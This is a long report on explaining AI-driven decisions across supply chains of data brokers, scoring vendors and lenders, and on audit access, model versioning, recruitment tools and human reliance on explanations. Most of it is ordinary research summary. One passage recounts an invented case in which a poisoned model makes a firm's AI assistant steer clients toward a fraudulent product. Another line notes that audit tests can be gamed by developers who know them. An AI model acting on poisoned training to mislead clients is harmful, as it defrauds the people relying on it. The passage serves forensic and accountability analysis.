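A lender cannot explain why it refused a loan if only another company holds the records it needs. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in UK financial firms. The trade news site Finextra, in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, put the 2022 share at 17%. It also reported that nearly half of the firms using AI only partially understood it, and linked this to the growth in outside suppliers.

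Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that these logs often omit the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and thresholds behind a particular result. The organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision therefore often lacks the evidence to do so.

### One refusal, three firms

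Suppose three firms share the work of calculating the declined applicant's score of 550 from the points table. A data broker collects records of people's debts and missed payments. A scoring vendor combines these with the applicant's income, awards points for the debt-to-income ratio and for missed payments, and sends the lender one score out of 150. The lender adds this score and its own points for income to its starting figure of 480.

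The vendor gave the declined applicant 30 points, all for having missed only one payment. Suppose the broker's records still list a loan costing £300 a month that the applicant has already repaid. Without it, monthly debts would fall from £1,274 to £974, the ratio would be 32%, and the vendor would award another 50 points. The applicant would then reach exactly 600 and get the loan.

| Handover | What the sender knows | What it passes on | What the receiver cannot see |
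|---|---|---|---|
| Broker to vendor | Every loan, its source and when the record last changed | Debts of £1,274 a month and one missed payment | That £300 comes from an out-of-date record |
| Vendor to lender | The ratio and the points for each feature | A score of 30 out of 150 | Whether debts or missed payments lowered the score |
| Lender to applicant | The vendor's score, the income points and the cut-off | A refusal because of a low credit score | That 50 more points would have been enough |

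Suppose a lender's decision depends on a vendor's score that reflects a mistake about the applicant's debts. The lender could run SHAP on its own model and correctly find that the score was the main reason for the decision. The applicant would recognise the mistake at once from a list of the debts, but neither the lender nor the vendor has that list. Using an interpretable model at each firm would not solve the problem, because every calculation in this chain is already simple addition.

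### Supply chains as graphs

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, represent such arrangements as directed graphs. Each node is a model or dataset, and an arrow runs from one node to another that uses it. A node's parents feed it directly, and its ancestors include its parents' suppliers and so on up the chain. A firm's whole system is then

f(x) = h(x, f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))

where x is the application, f₁ to fₙ are the suppliers' systems and h is the firm's own model. The lender can examine h, but the applicant's result came from f.

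A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues define hidden interactions as those between suppliers too far up the chain for the firm to see. Suppose the lender also buys a fraud score from a fourth company, which uses the same data broker. The mistake about the repaid loan could then lower both scores. The lender would treat them as two independent warnings and give the applicant two reasons for the refusal, though both came from the same mistake.

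Fine-tuning, in which a firm trains an existing model further on its own data, makes the contributions even harder to separate. Different combinations of base model and data could produce the same behaviour, so an investigator cannot tell from the finished model which supplier was responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) describes a similar difficulty when firms train models on other models' outputs, because an output may have more than one possible source.

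### How errors grow when firms pass on explanations

The first case study in *AI Supply Chains* concerns a firm that must explain its decisions but cannot freely test its suppliers' models. Each supplier sends a local linear formula, like LIME's, that explains its own part, and the firm combines these explanations.

The firm combines these formulas by multiplying their coefficients. If £1 of extra income raises the vendor's score by 0.2 points, and each vendor point raises the lender's score by 1.5 points, then £1 raises the lender's score by 0.3 points through this route. Errors also multiply, so if the vendor's estimate is 20% too high and the lender's is 10% too high, the combined estimate is 32% too high.

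Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on this error for d firms in a single line:

error at the last firm ≤ C₃^(d−1) × error at the first supplier + C₄ (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

Here "error" means the expected squared distance between an explanation and the one that someone with access to every model could compute. C₃ is larger when the models are more sensitive to their inputs or each firm's estimates are noisier. C₄ depends on the noise and on the size of the true explanations. If the error at the first supplier and C₄ are both 0.01, the limits are as follows.

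| Firms in the chain | Limit if C₃ = 1.5 | Limit if C₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.208 | 0.020 |

The limit therefore grows exponentially only if C₃ is greater than 1. If each model dampens changes in its inputs enough, the error levels off. Hopkins and colleagues show that some chains reach the limit exactly, but typical chains may have much smaller errors. The proof also assumes that the firms' errors are independent and average out to zero. A supplier that always leaves out an embarrassing factor would break that assumption.

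They then simulated firms that could have several suppliers, each with suppliers of its own. A firm with three suppliers, each of which has three more, depends on 12 other models. The models were small neural networks trained on artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 trials, the researchers explained 100 cases twice, once by combining the firms' explanations and once by applying LIME to the whole system.

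The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain got longer and as each firm had more suppliers. The squared difference between them also grew at the median and the 90th percentile, but seemed to shrink slightly at the 10th, where it was already very small. Hopkins and colleagues plot these trends instead of giving a single rate of loss.

They also measured how far an applicant would have to move in the direction each explanation suggested before the decision changed. The combined explanation consistently required a longer move, and the extra distance grew with the length and width of the chain. An applicant who followed it would therefore have to do more than necessary to get a loan.

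LIME fitted its formulas to only 50 or 100 samples, so the explanation of the whole system was noisy too, and LIME itself probably caused some of the disagreement. Hopkins and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not train the models under realistic conditions. The trends are plausible and agree with the theorem, but we can infer little from their size about a lender with two suppliers.

### Asking suppliers to explain their part

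Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, propose a way for firms to build a joint explanation without sharing their models. The lender works out how much the vendor's score contributed to its decision and sends that number to the vendor. The vendor divides it among its own features:

feature's share = vendor's attribution × (lender's attribution for the score ÷ change in the score)

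Suppose they compare the declined applicant with a customer who has the same income, a debt ratio of 30% and no missed payments. That customer's vendor score is 110, 80 points higher than the applicant's. The vendor attributes 50 points of the gap to debts and 30 to the missed payment. The lender's total also differs by 80 points, so the fraction is 1 and the shares stay the same. If the lender's model counted each vendor point twice, the fraction would be 2 and the shares would be 100 and 60.

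Chen and colleagues tested the method on a home-equity credit dataset. They split its features among a simulated fraud-scoring company, a credit-scoring company and a bank. The bank's own explanation showed mainly that the fraud and credit scores were important. The joint explanation showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of a customer's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since a recent missed payment.

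They then hid the features the method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. The method did about as well as the best alternatives, which need access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster.

The method works only if every firm cooperates and compares the applicant with the same group of customers. If the vendor used the national average while the lender used its approved customers, their numbers could not be combined correctly. The method is also an approximation, and for high-stakes decisions Chen and colleagues prefer exact methods or interpretable models where firms can use them.

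For the declined applicant, the joint explanation would show that debts lowered the score by 50 points. This is much more informative than "low credit score", but it would not reveal that £300 of the debts no longer existed.

### What each level of access allows

A firm or auditor with more access can produce better explanations than one that depends on its suppliers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (the full model) and outside-the-box access (code, data, documents and internal test results). For a lender or its auditor, the main differences are these:

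| Access | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | LIME, KernelSHAP, counterfactuals, and tests that change one detail | Whether the model or a separate filter produced the result |
| Output probabilities | Seeing how close the model came to another answer, and detecting small changes to the model | How the model arrived at the probabilities |
| Weights and internal activations | Integrated Gradients, circuit tracing and interventions on the model | Where the model learned its behaviour |
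| Training data | Searching for copied text, checking who is missing and, with the weights, estimating influence | Why the developer chose those data |
| Design records | Finding out who set the cut-off and what faults the developer already knew about | Whether the running system matches the records |

Even queries can be expensive. LIME may need hundreds or thousands of them for one explanation, so if the vendor charged 50p a score, 1,000 queries would cost £500 per applicant. Checking a suspected mistake is much cheaper. If the vendor accepts hypothetical applications, the lender could resubmit the application without the £300 loan for another 50p and see the score rise to 80.

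*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it provides direct evidence of what the system does. An auditor can put thousands of applications through an AI system, which would be impractical with a panel of human decision-makers. (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses hiring as its example.)

Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers they cover and nothing else. These positions are compatible, since an auditor may need queries in every case and access to the weights in some. An auditor can use queries alone to find out whether paying off a debt changes the score, but needs to look inside a network to find out whether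 it infers an applicant's sex as an intermediate step.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces this to poisoned training examples. The firm has the prompts, retrieved documents and tool logs, but can show only that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. A regulator sees only outputs, so it cannot tell a fault in the model from one in its inputs.

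The full text that a model receives may disappear after each request unless someone logs it. The weights and training data last much longer, but only the provider can usually examine them. The firm that first notices a problem may therefore have lost the text and have no access to the weights or training data.

### Models that change after the decision

An applicant may complain months after a refusal. If the lender reruns the application and gets an approval, it needs to know whether the model has changed. A vendor can easily store old copies of a points table or a set of boosted trees, but a lender that uses a language model over the internet usually has no copy to store.

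In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offered versioned or dated model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it changed the underlying model across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A lender that logged only that name could not tell which model had assessed an applicant.

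A provider may keep a version name fixed but change the instructions it adds to each prompt, a safety filter or the rules that route requests between models. None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to verify that the system answering their requests was the one described in its safety report. One person scored the developers using public information, and a co-author checked the evidence. A large bank might obtain more information under a private contract.

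Outsiders can sometimes detect changes for themselves. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to hosted models every hour and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They averaged these for each token over one window of responses and compared them with the next:

S = (1/n) Σ |average before − average after|

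The sum runs over the n tokens observed, and a large S suggests that something has changed. In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method detected changes as small as one step of extra training. At the prices they used, hourly monitoring cost about 14 cents a year per model, compared with $146 or more for two alternatives.

Researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses through which customers use a model) from 10 companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with publicly available weights, which customers might expect to be stable. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

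Nobody confirmed these changes, and some may have been in hardware or software rather than the model. The method also needs output probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. The method can warn a lender that an old decision may no longer be reproducible, but it cannot restore the old model.

An update can matter to a particular applicant even if the new model is better overall. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes "negative flips", in which a newer version fails on cases that the older one handled correctly. Even without an update, a hosted model can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, because the provider processes requests in batches and on different machines. These differences could change the result for an applicant close to the cut-off. The lender therefore needs to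 save the original output, because rerunning the application may not reproduce it.

### Agents that call other models and tools

A lender might instead use an AI agent that requests debt data from the broker, calls the vendor's model, looks up the lender's policy and writes a recommendation. Each call adds a possible point of failure. Researchers call the search for a failure's cause "failure attribution". *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two measures. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which a method finds the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Agent accuracy requires only that the method identify the right agent, which may have taken many steps.

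Identifying the step that caused a failure is much harder than identifying the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several methods on a standard set of failures and found that all were markedly less accurate at identifying the step. This matters to the declined applicant because a lender that knows only that its data-gathering agent failed does not know which record to correct.

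There may be no single correct answer to what caused an error. The broker supplied a record of a loan that had been repaid, but the agent that wrote the recommendation may also have missed a bank statement showing that the loan had ended. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that language models did well when researchers sampled several answers and judged them against several expert views. A lender could use those answers to decide what to check, but they would be less useful for deciding which of three firms should compensate the applicant.

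### Contracts, version records and access for auditors

Contracts could prevent much of the loss of information in the loan case. The lender could require the broker to supply the source and date of each debt, and the vendor to return the points for each feature along with the model version. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes written agreements as a way to get more information than EU law requires a model's provider to share.

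Contract terms can also make explanation harder. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that prohibited benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that might cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause, and news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A lender testing its supplier's system is less likely to count as a competitor, but an independent auditor might hesitate to run tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

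Better evidence supports keeping organised records. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested whether a language model acting as an auditor could reconstruct 44 runs of an AI system that develops financial strategies. When the records were organised by stage and linked, the model found all the requested evidence and replayed all 44 decisions. When the same files were in no particular order, it found 43.2% of the evidence and replayed none of the decisions. With only the final files, it found 27.6% of the evidence and replayed none of the decisions.

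The auditor had a limited number of lookups, and one allowed more might have done better with the disorganised files. The test also covered only one system, whose designers controlled what it saved, whereas a lender that buys its system from a vendor cannot organise records the vendor never sends.

For hosted models, a useful record identifies the exact version of the model. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes if they do. Customers can still query older versions, so a lender could record the hash with each decision and later return to the same version. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they studied, but Replicate's system shows that the obstacle is not technical. The lender would also need to log its settings and software versions, as *LLM Output Drift* (2025)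 did in its tests of financial tasks.

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show what went into it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that each supplier sign a machine-readable statement of what its model or dataset came from, without revealing trade secrets. These statements could reveal that the same broker is behind the lender's credit and fraud scores. Firms would have to agree on what to record and who may read it, and a signature would show who made a statement but not whether it was true.

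Auditors can sometimes examine a model without receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any test on the model, including tests of its internal workings, but cannot take the weights away. A scoring vendor could offer this through a restricted interface or in a secure room. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access would help evaluators miss fewer problems, but acknowledges that it would mean extra work for the developer's staff and a small risk of leaks.

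Deeper access has so far depended largely on developers' consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the most advanced models can often only query them, although government institutes in the US and UK have had more access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. The institutes' evaluations mainly concern dangerous capabilities. Developers can therefore grant deeper access, but a lender's auditor would still have to negotiate it with the scoring vendor, and negotiate separately with the broker to see the record of the £300 loan.

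## How an organisation's procedures decide which questions can be answered

Suppose the lender has all the information it needs from its suppliers, including the source of each debt, the points for each feature and the exact version of the model. It also lets loan officers approve applicants who score up to 60 points below the cut-off if they see a good reason. The declined applicant's score of 550 was within that range, so an officer could have approved the loan. The file contains only the score and the word "declined". Even with full information about the model, nobody can now tell whether an officer considered the case and rejected it or never opened it.

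Brännström and colleagues built their account of transparency around gaps like this one. They argue that a system is transparent only to someone in a particular role, and only to the degree that its structure and records can settle the questions that person legitimately needs answered. They call this property answerability. A question is legitimate if it arises from the person's rights, duties or practical responsibilities.

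### Roles, knowledge and records

Brännström and colleagues start by drawing the whole decision process as a network, including the parts that people carry out. The network has sites, which hold information such as a CV or a score, and channels, which are steps, such as an interview or a meeting, that turn some information into other information.

They then define a role by three things:

- the questions that people in the role legitimately need answered
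- their knowledge of the structure, meaning which steps exist and what each one does
- their access to records, meaning the values those steps produced in actual cases.

An auditor needs an organisation's written policy to interpret its case records, but the policy doesn't show what happened in a particular case. For example, a lender's policy may allow officers to approve applicants below the cut-off. To find out whether an officer considered doing so for a particular applicant, the auditor needs the case log.

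The condition for answerability treats a question as a list of possible answers. In simplified form, let K be all the versions of events that fit what the role can see, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the versions that fit each possible answer. The question is answerable for that role if

K ⊆ Aᵢ for exactly one i

A question is answerable if everything the person can see, K, is compatible with only one answer. If K rules out some answers but leaves several open, the question is partly answerable. For the declined applicant, A₁ might be "an officer considered the case and refused" and A₂ "no officer looked at it", and the file fits both. If the software had logged when the officer opened the file and what reason they gave, only A₁ would remain.

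The method is designed to avoid conclusions that missing information could overturn. Suppose the applicant can see the points for income, debts and missed payments, but the lender also has an unpublished rule that lets it refuse people regardless of their points. The applicant can't then conclude that the points led to the refusal, even though every visible number is accurate.

### One recruitment tool, three ways to use it

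Brännström and colleagues tried the method on a commercial AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They held more than ten hours of individual interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the tool's provider, read both organisations' documents, and checked their networks with the people involved. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the results about its use are predictions.

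For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored the CVs on a four-grade scale. They then met to agree on a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates took a personality test and had an interview. The recruiter checked their references, and the hiring manager made the final choice.

The AI tool interviews candidates by chat. It scores each answer separately, using rules for simple questions and language models for the rest, then combines the scores and ranks the candidates. It does not use their CVs for scoring. The municipality could fit it into the existing process in several ways:

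- **Filter only.** The tool takes applications and removes people who lack a mandatory requirement. Staff assess everyone else as before.
- **AI ranking before a meeting.** The tool's scores replace those of the recruiter and the hiring manager, who still meet to choose a shortlist but have not scored anyone themselves.
- **AI cut-off.** There is no meeting. Candidates above a threshold go on to the personality test and interview, and the municipality's staff never consider the others.

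The researchers rated 24 questions from five roles. The table shows five of the questions. "Via staff" means the person asking has to get the answer from someone in another role.

| Question | Before the tool | Filter only | AI ranking, then meeting | AI cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes, via staff | Yes, via staff | Partly, via staff | Partly, via staff |
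| Recruiter: Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly above the cut-off, no below it |
| HR manager: Which steps touch personal data, and can we trace the data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Appeals assessor: What was the decision based on? | Yes, via staff | Yes, via staff | Partly | Partly |
| Appeals assessor: Do the records show that staff followed the procedure? | No | No | Partly | Partly |

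The last three columns describe the same software and differ only in how the municipality uses it. When the municipality uses the tool as a filter, none of these answers change. When the tool's ranking replaces the staff's own scores, a recruiter who used to judge each CV has only the tool's scores and the candidates' chat answers. Brännström and colleagues expect the ranking to dominate the meeting, because accepting it takes no effort, while challenging it means going through the detailed scores for each candidate. With a cut-off, the recruiter can't say whether a candidate below it met the criteria, because the process doesn't require the recruiter to assess that candidate.

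The last question in the table became more answerable with AI. Before the tool, the appeals assessor could not check the procedure because the municipality kept no formal record of why the meeting chose one candidate over another. The tool saves answers and scores, so at least part of the process is now recorded. The HR manager's question about how staff reached a decision also went from unanswerable to partly answerable, judging from records alone, when the AI ranking came before the meeting. These gains depend on how little the municipality had recorded before, and taking minutes could have brought much the same benefit without AI.

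### A hidden scorer and unrecorded meetings

The provider sends the answers of a minority of candidates to outside human evaluators instead of having the AI score them. At the time of the assessment, the tool's output did not show which candidates these were. The AI scores each answer on its own, while a human evaluator takes earlier answers into account, so two candidates with the same total may have earned it in different ways.

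Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeal from a candidate who gave hostile answers to two early questions and then answered the next 16 well, but got low scores for all of them. If the AI scored the answers, the low scores are hard to explain. If a person scored them, the hostile answers may have biased the later scores. The appeals assessor has every question, answer and score, but cannot tell whether the AI or a person did the scoring. The HR manager also can't trace personal data, because some of it goes to human evaluators who do not appear in the output.

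In the unrecorded selection meetings, staff combined their scores with broader impressions of the candidates and kept only personal notes. The shortlist would look the same whether a hiring manager's friends had earned their places or been favoured.

Both problems were fixable. After the assessment, the municipality began logging informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates had received human scores. According to Brännström and colleagues, wherever they marked one of these problems against a rating, it was the only thing keeping that rating from being higher. Two fairly small changes could therefore help several roles at once.

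The ratings deserve some caution. They cover one tool in one municipality, and the example is its process for senior posts. The mathematical condition is exact, but the modellers had to decide which questions belong to each role, what the network looks like and when an answer counts as partial. They used what interviewees said about their professional responsibilities as a stand-in for their legal obligations. Another team might well produce a different table. Brännström also co-owns the firm that carried out the paid assessment, though the firm received nothing for the research. The hidden scorer and the missing minutes are firmer findings, because they are specific facts and both organisations acted on them.

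### Records, responsibility and the power to act

A lender could keep better records by changing how loan officers work. Ramachandram and colleagues describe a bank that adds a step to its approval process, in which the officer reads the AI's recommendation and explanation, compares them with the usual criteria, and decides whether to follow, modify or override the recommendation. The bank also trains its officers and documents how the explanation influenced each decision. The lender could then tell a declined applicant whether anyone had considered an exception. Officers in a hurry might still type "agreed" in every file, so someone would need to read a sample of the records.

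Someone also has to be responsible for producing the answer. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* lists who should contribute. A product manager sets out what explanations the system must provide, and the development team builds the system and extracts the explanations. The staff who use the model weigh its output against other evidence. Compliance staff check that the process follows the law, and senior management has overall responsibility. A firm that buys its model is still primarily responsible for making sure the system can produce an explanation. The regulator adds that compliance staff who handle complaints need a more detailed understanding of how the firm reached a decision, and training in how to convey it.

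Information is of limited use to staff who can't act on it. In the municipality, the provider's system lacked good ways to search answers, change an assessment or rerun it with different inputs. Brännström and colleagues found this almost as damaging as the hidden scorer and the missing minutes. Suppose a complaints handler at the lender discovers that the applicant's £300-a-month loan was repaid long ago. The handler knows that a figure in the file is wrong, but can't tell whether the error mattered without correcting it and rerunning the score. When they do, the score rises to 600. They then need the authority to reverse the refusal, or quick access to someone who has it.

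### Why time and experience matter

Brännström and colleagues do not consider whether the person who receives an answer understands it, reasoning that a true answer has to exist before anyone can explain it. The lender still has to explain the answer so that the person understands it, often in one short phone call.

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows N_R concepts, and the listener already knows N_K of them, but not the one that needs explaining. The explainer tries one concept at a time until they reach a shared one, then connects it to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

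E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

Suppose a loan officer knows 100 relevant concepts and each attempt takes 30 seconds. With 19 shared concepts, the officer needs 5 attempts on average, or two and a half minutes. With four, it takes 20 attempts, or 10 minutes. With one, it takes 50 attempts, or 25 minutes, which is longer than most callers would wait.

Each failed attempt also gives both people reason to think they have less in common than they hoped, so giving up can be rational even when a shared concept exists. Truong and colleagues assume that both people are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly, so explanations in the model fail only for lack of time. When an explanation fails, the listener must either trust or reject the result without understanding it.

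The model probably overstates how hard an experienced officer's job is, because it assumes an explainer who doesn't know which concepts the listener shares. Someone who has spoken to hundreds of applicants will start with monthly repayments, not feature attributions. Training can likewise shorten the search for shared concepts. Where time is very short, organisations may have to accept less complete explanations. For example, Ramachandram and colleagues note that radiologists treating stroke patients may need a quick, targeted explanation because a complete one would delay treatment.

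### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Most of the recent experiments measure what people do with an explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. People over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice, and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Overall accuracy can hide this distinction, since someone who accepts everything a good model recommends will usually be right without understanding anything.

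In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone received advice from a language model, which was correct for 75% of the cars. Half also received written explanations.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
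| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Correct decisions overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The explanations improved overall accuracy only because people agreed with the AI more often. People did not get better at noticing its mistakes, and the small fall in that row could easily be chance. Anyone who had accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice more than twice as often as they overrode wrong advice.

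Mishra and colleagues showed half the participants two extra verdicts from the AI, one based only on each car's photographs and the other only on its specifications. People followed the AI's advice more often when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. Showing the verdicts reduced the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. A loan officer who sees a low credit score next to a high fraud score might make the same mistake, especially if both scores come from one data broker.

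Other recent experiments found similar problems. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) showed people a prediction first and an explanation afterwards. After the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.67% when the prediction was wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% when it was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation but lower with explanations designed to persuade. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which recommendations with explanations may have led to worse decisions than recommendations alone.

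The type of explanation may make some difference to how well people decide. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each, with no AI, AI advice alone, or advice with one of four kinds of explanation. Feature attributions did not significantly improve accuracy. People rated counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions, yet exploratory results suggest that counterfactuals helped them decide correctly. The participants had little experience of judging loans, so professional loan officers might respond differently.

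These experiments tested people's decisions, not their ability to predict what the model would do with another case, which is a separate skill. An officer might learn that the model always penalises a debt ratio above 35% and still not know when the penalty is a mistake.

### What changes when loan officers know more than the model

Explanations have worked better in some real lending decisions. *The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

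In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains that seeing the algorithm's reasons made evaluators better at choosing when to disagree with it, because they could spot cases where its main factors contradicted each other. They did not disagree much more often, but they refused fewer qualified borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, so Lu recommends that banks define who may override the algorithm and when, and regularly review how overrides affect both kinds of error.

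Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the algorithm's decisions when they had only extensive information or only explanations. When they had both, they significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm alone. Lu took part in both studies, so replication by other researchers at other lenders would strengthen the finding.

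These evaluators may have done better because they could combine the explanation with something else they knew. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) supports this idea with a reanalysis of two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because in that task the explanations added little to what people could already see. A list of the applicant's three largest risk factors may be equally unhelpful to an officer who has the same figures on screen, but it becomes useful if the officer knows that one of the figures is out of date.

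Loan officers' own knowledge also seems to matter. Using data from a small-business lender, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they collected and used more soft information, meaning information that is hard to record in a spreadsheet. They added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

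Organisations can also protect people's own judgement by collecting it separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined 50,390 decisions that 1,423 people made with explained AI advice, across 16 experimental conditions. A procedure that combined independent human and AI judgements was more accurate in 11 of the 16. For expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on AI advice alone, while the independent procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The municipality would lose this independence if the AI ranking replaced the separate scores its recruiter and hiring manager used to give.

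### When staff follow biased advice or avoid the explanation

Many organisations rely on a person to catch unfair AI recommendations, but this often fails. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were just as likely to follow an AI system whether or not its developers had designed it to be fair.

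In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés alongside simulated AI systems that favoured certain races. People's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to a trade press report on the study, HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. By contrast, in a randomised field experiment in college admissions, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found that arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected experts' decisions (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

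Staff may also choose not to look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided who should get a real $10,000 loan, with access to an AI system's predictions of default risk. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But only about 45% chose to see the explanations, while about 80% chose to see the risk scores, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

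Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment were more eager to see the predictions and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people with neutral pay. The gap almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information. Loan officers paid by repayment rates might therefore leave explanations unopened in the cases an auditor would care about most, even if the lender provides an accurate explanation of every score.

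Chan also tested whether people recognise when an explanation would be useful. Participants saw a borrower whom the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap would probably be wrong. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them. Loan officers may need similar training to see that an explanation is most useful when they have information the model lacks.

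## What organisations disclose by choice and by law

A lender can have every record it needs to explain why it refused a loan and still decide not to share the explanation. Openness may win customers, but it may also help competitors or give a rejected applicant grounds to sue. The companies that supply the lender's models and data face the same choice.

### What AI developers publish

The most detailed measure of voluntary disclosure covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a company's main model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 what happens once people use it. Two researchers independently scored each company and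 agreed on 89.4% of the scores. The companies could then correct mistakes and add information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score was still only 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed far more about their rules for customers than about what went into their models.

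| Topic | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data, such as size and languages | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and energy used in development | 26% |
| Who uses the model and which products contain it | 29% |
| How the company obtained its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

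Information can be hard to use even when companies publish a lot of it. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A lender that sees a high score on a test of financial reasoning therefore can't tell whether the answers were in the model's training data.

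A high score on the Index means that a company discloses what it does, not that it behaves well. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

### How much disclosure fell

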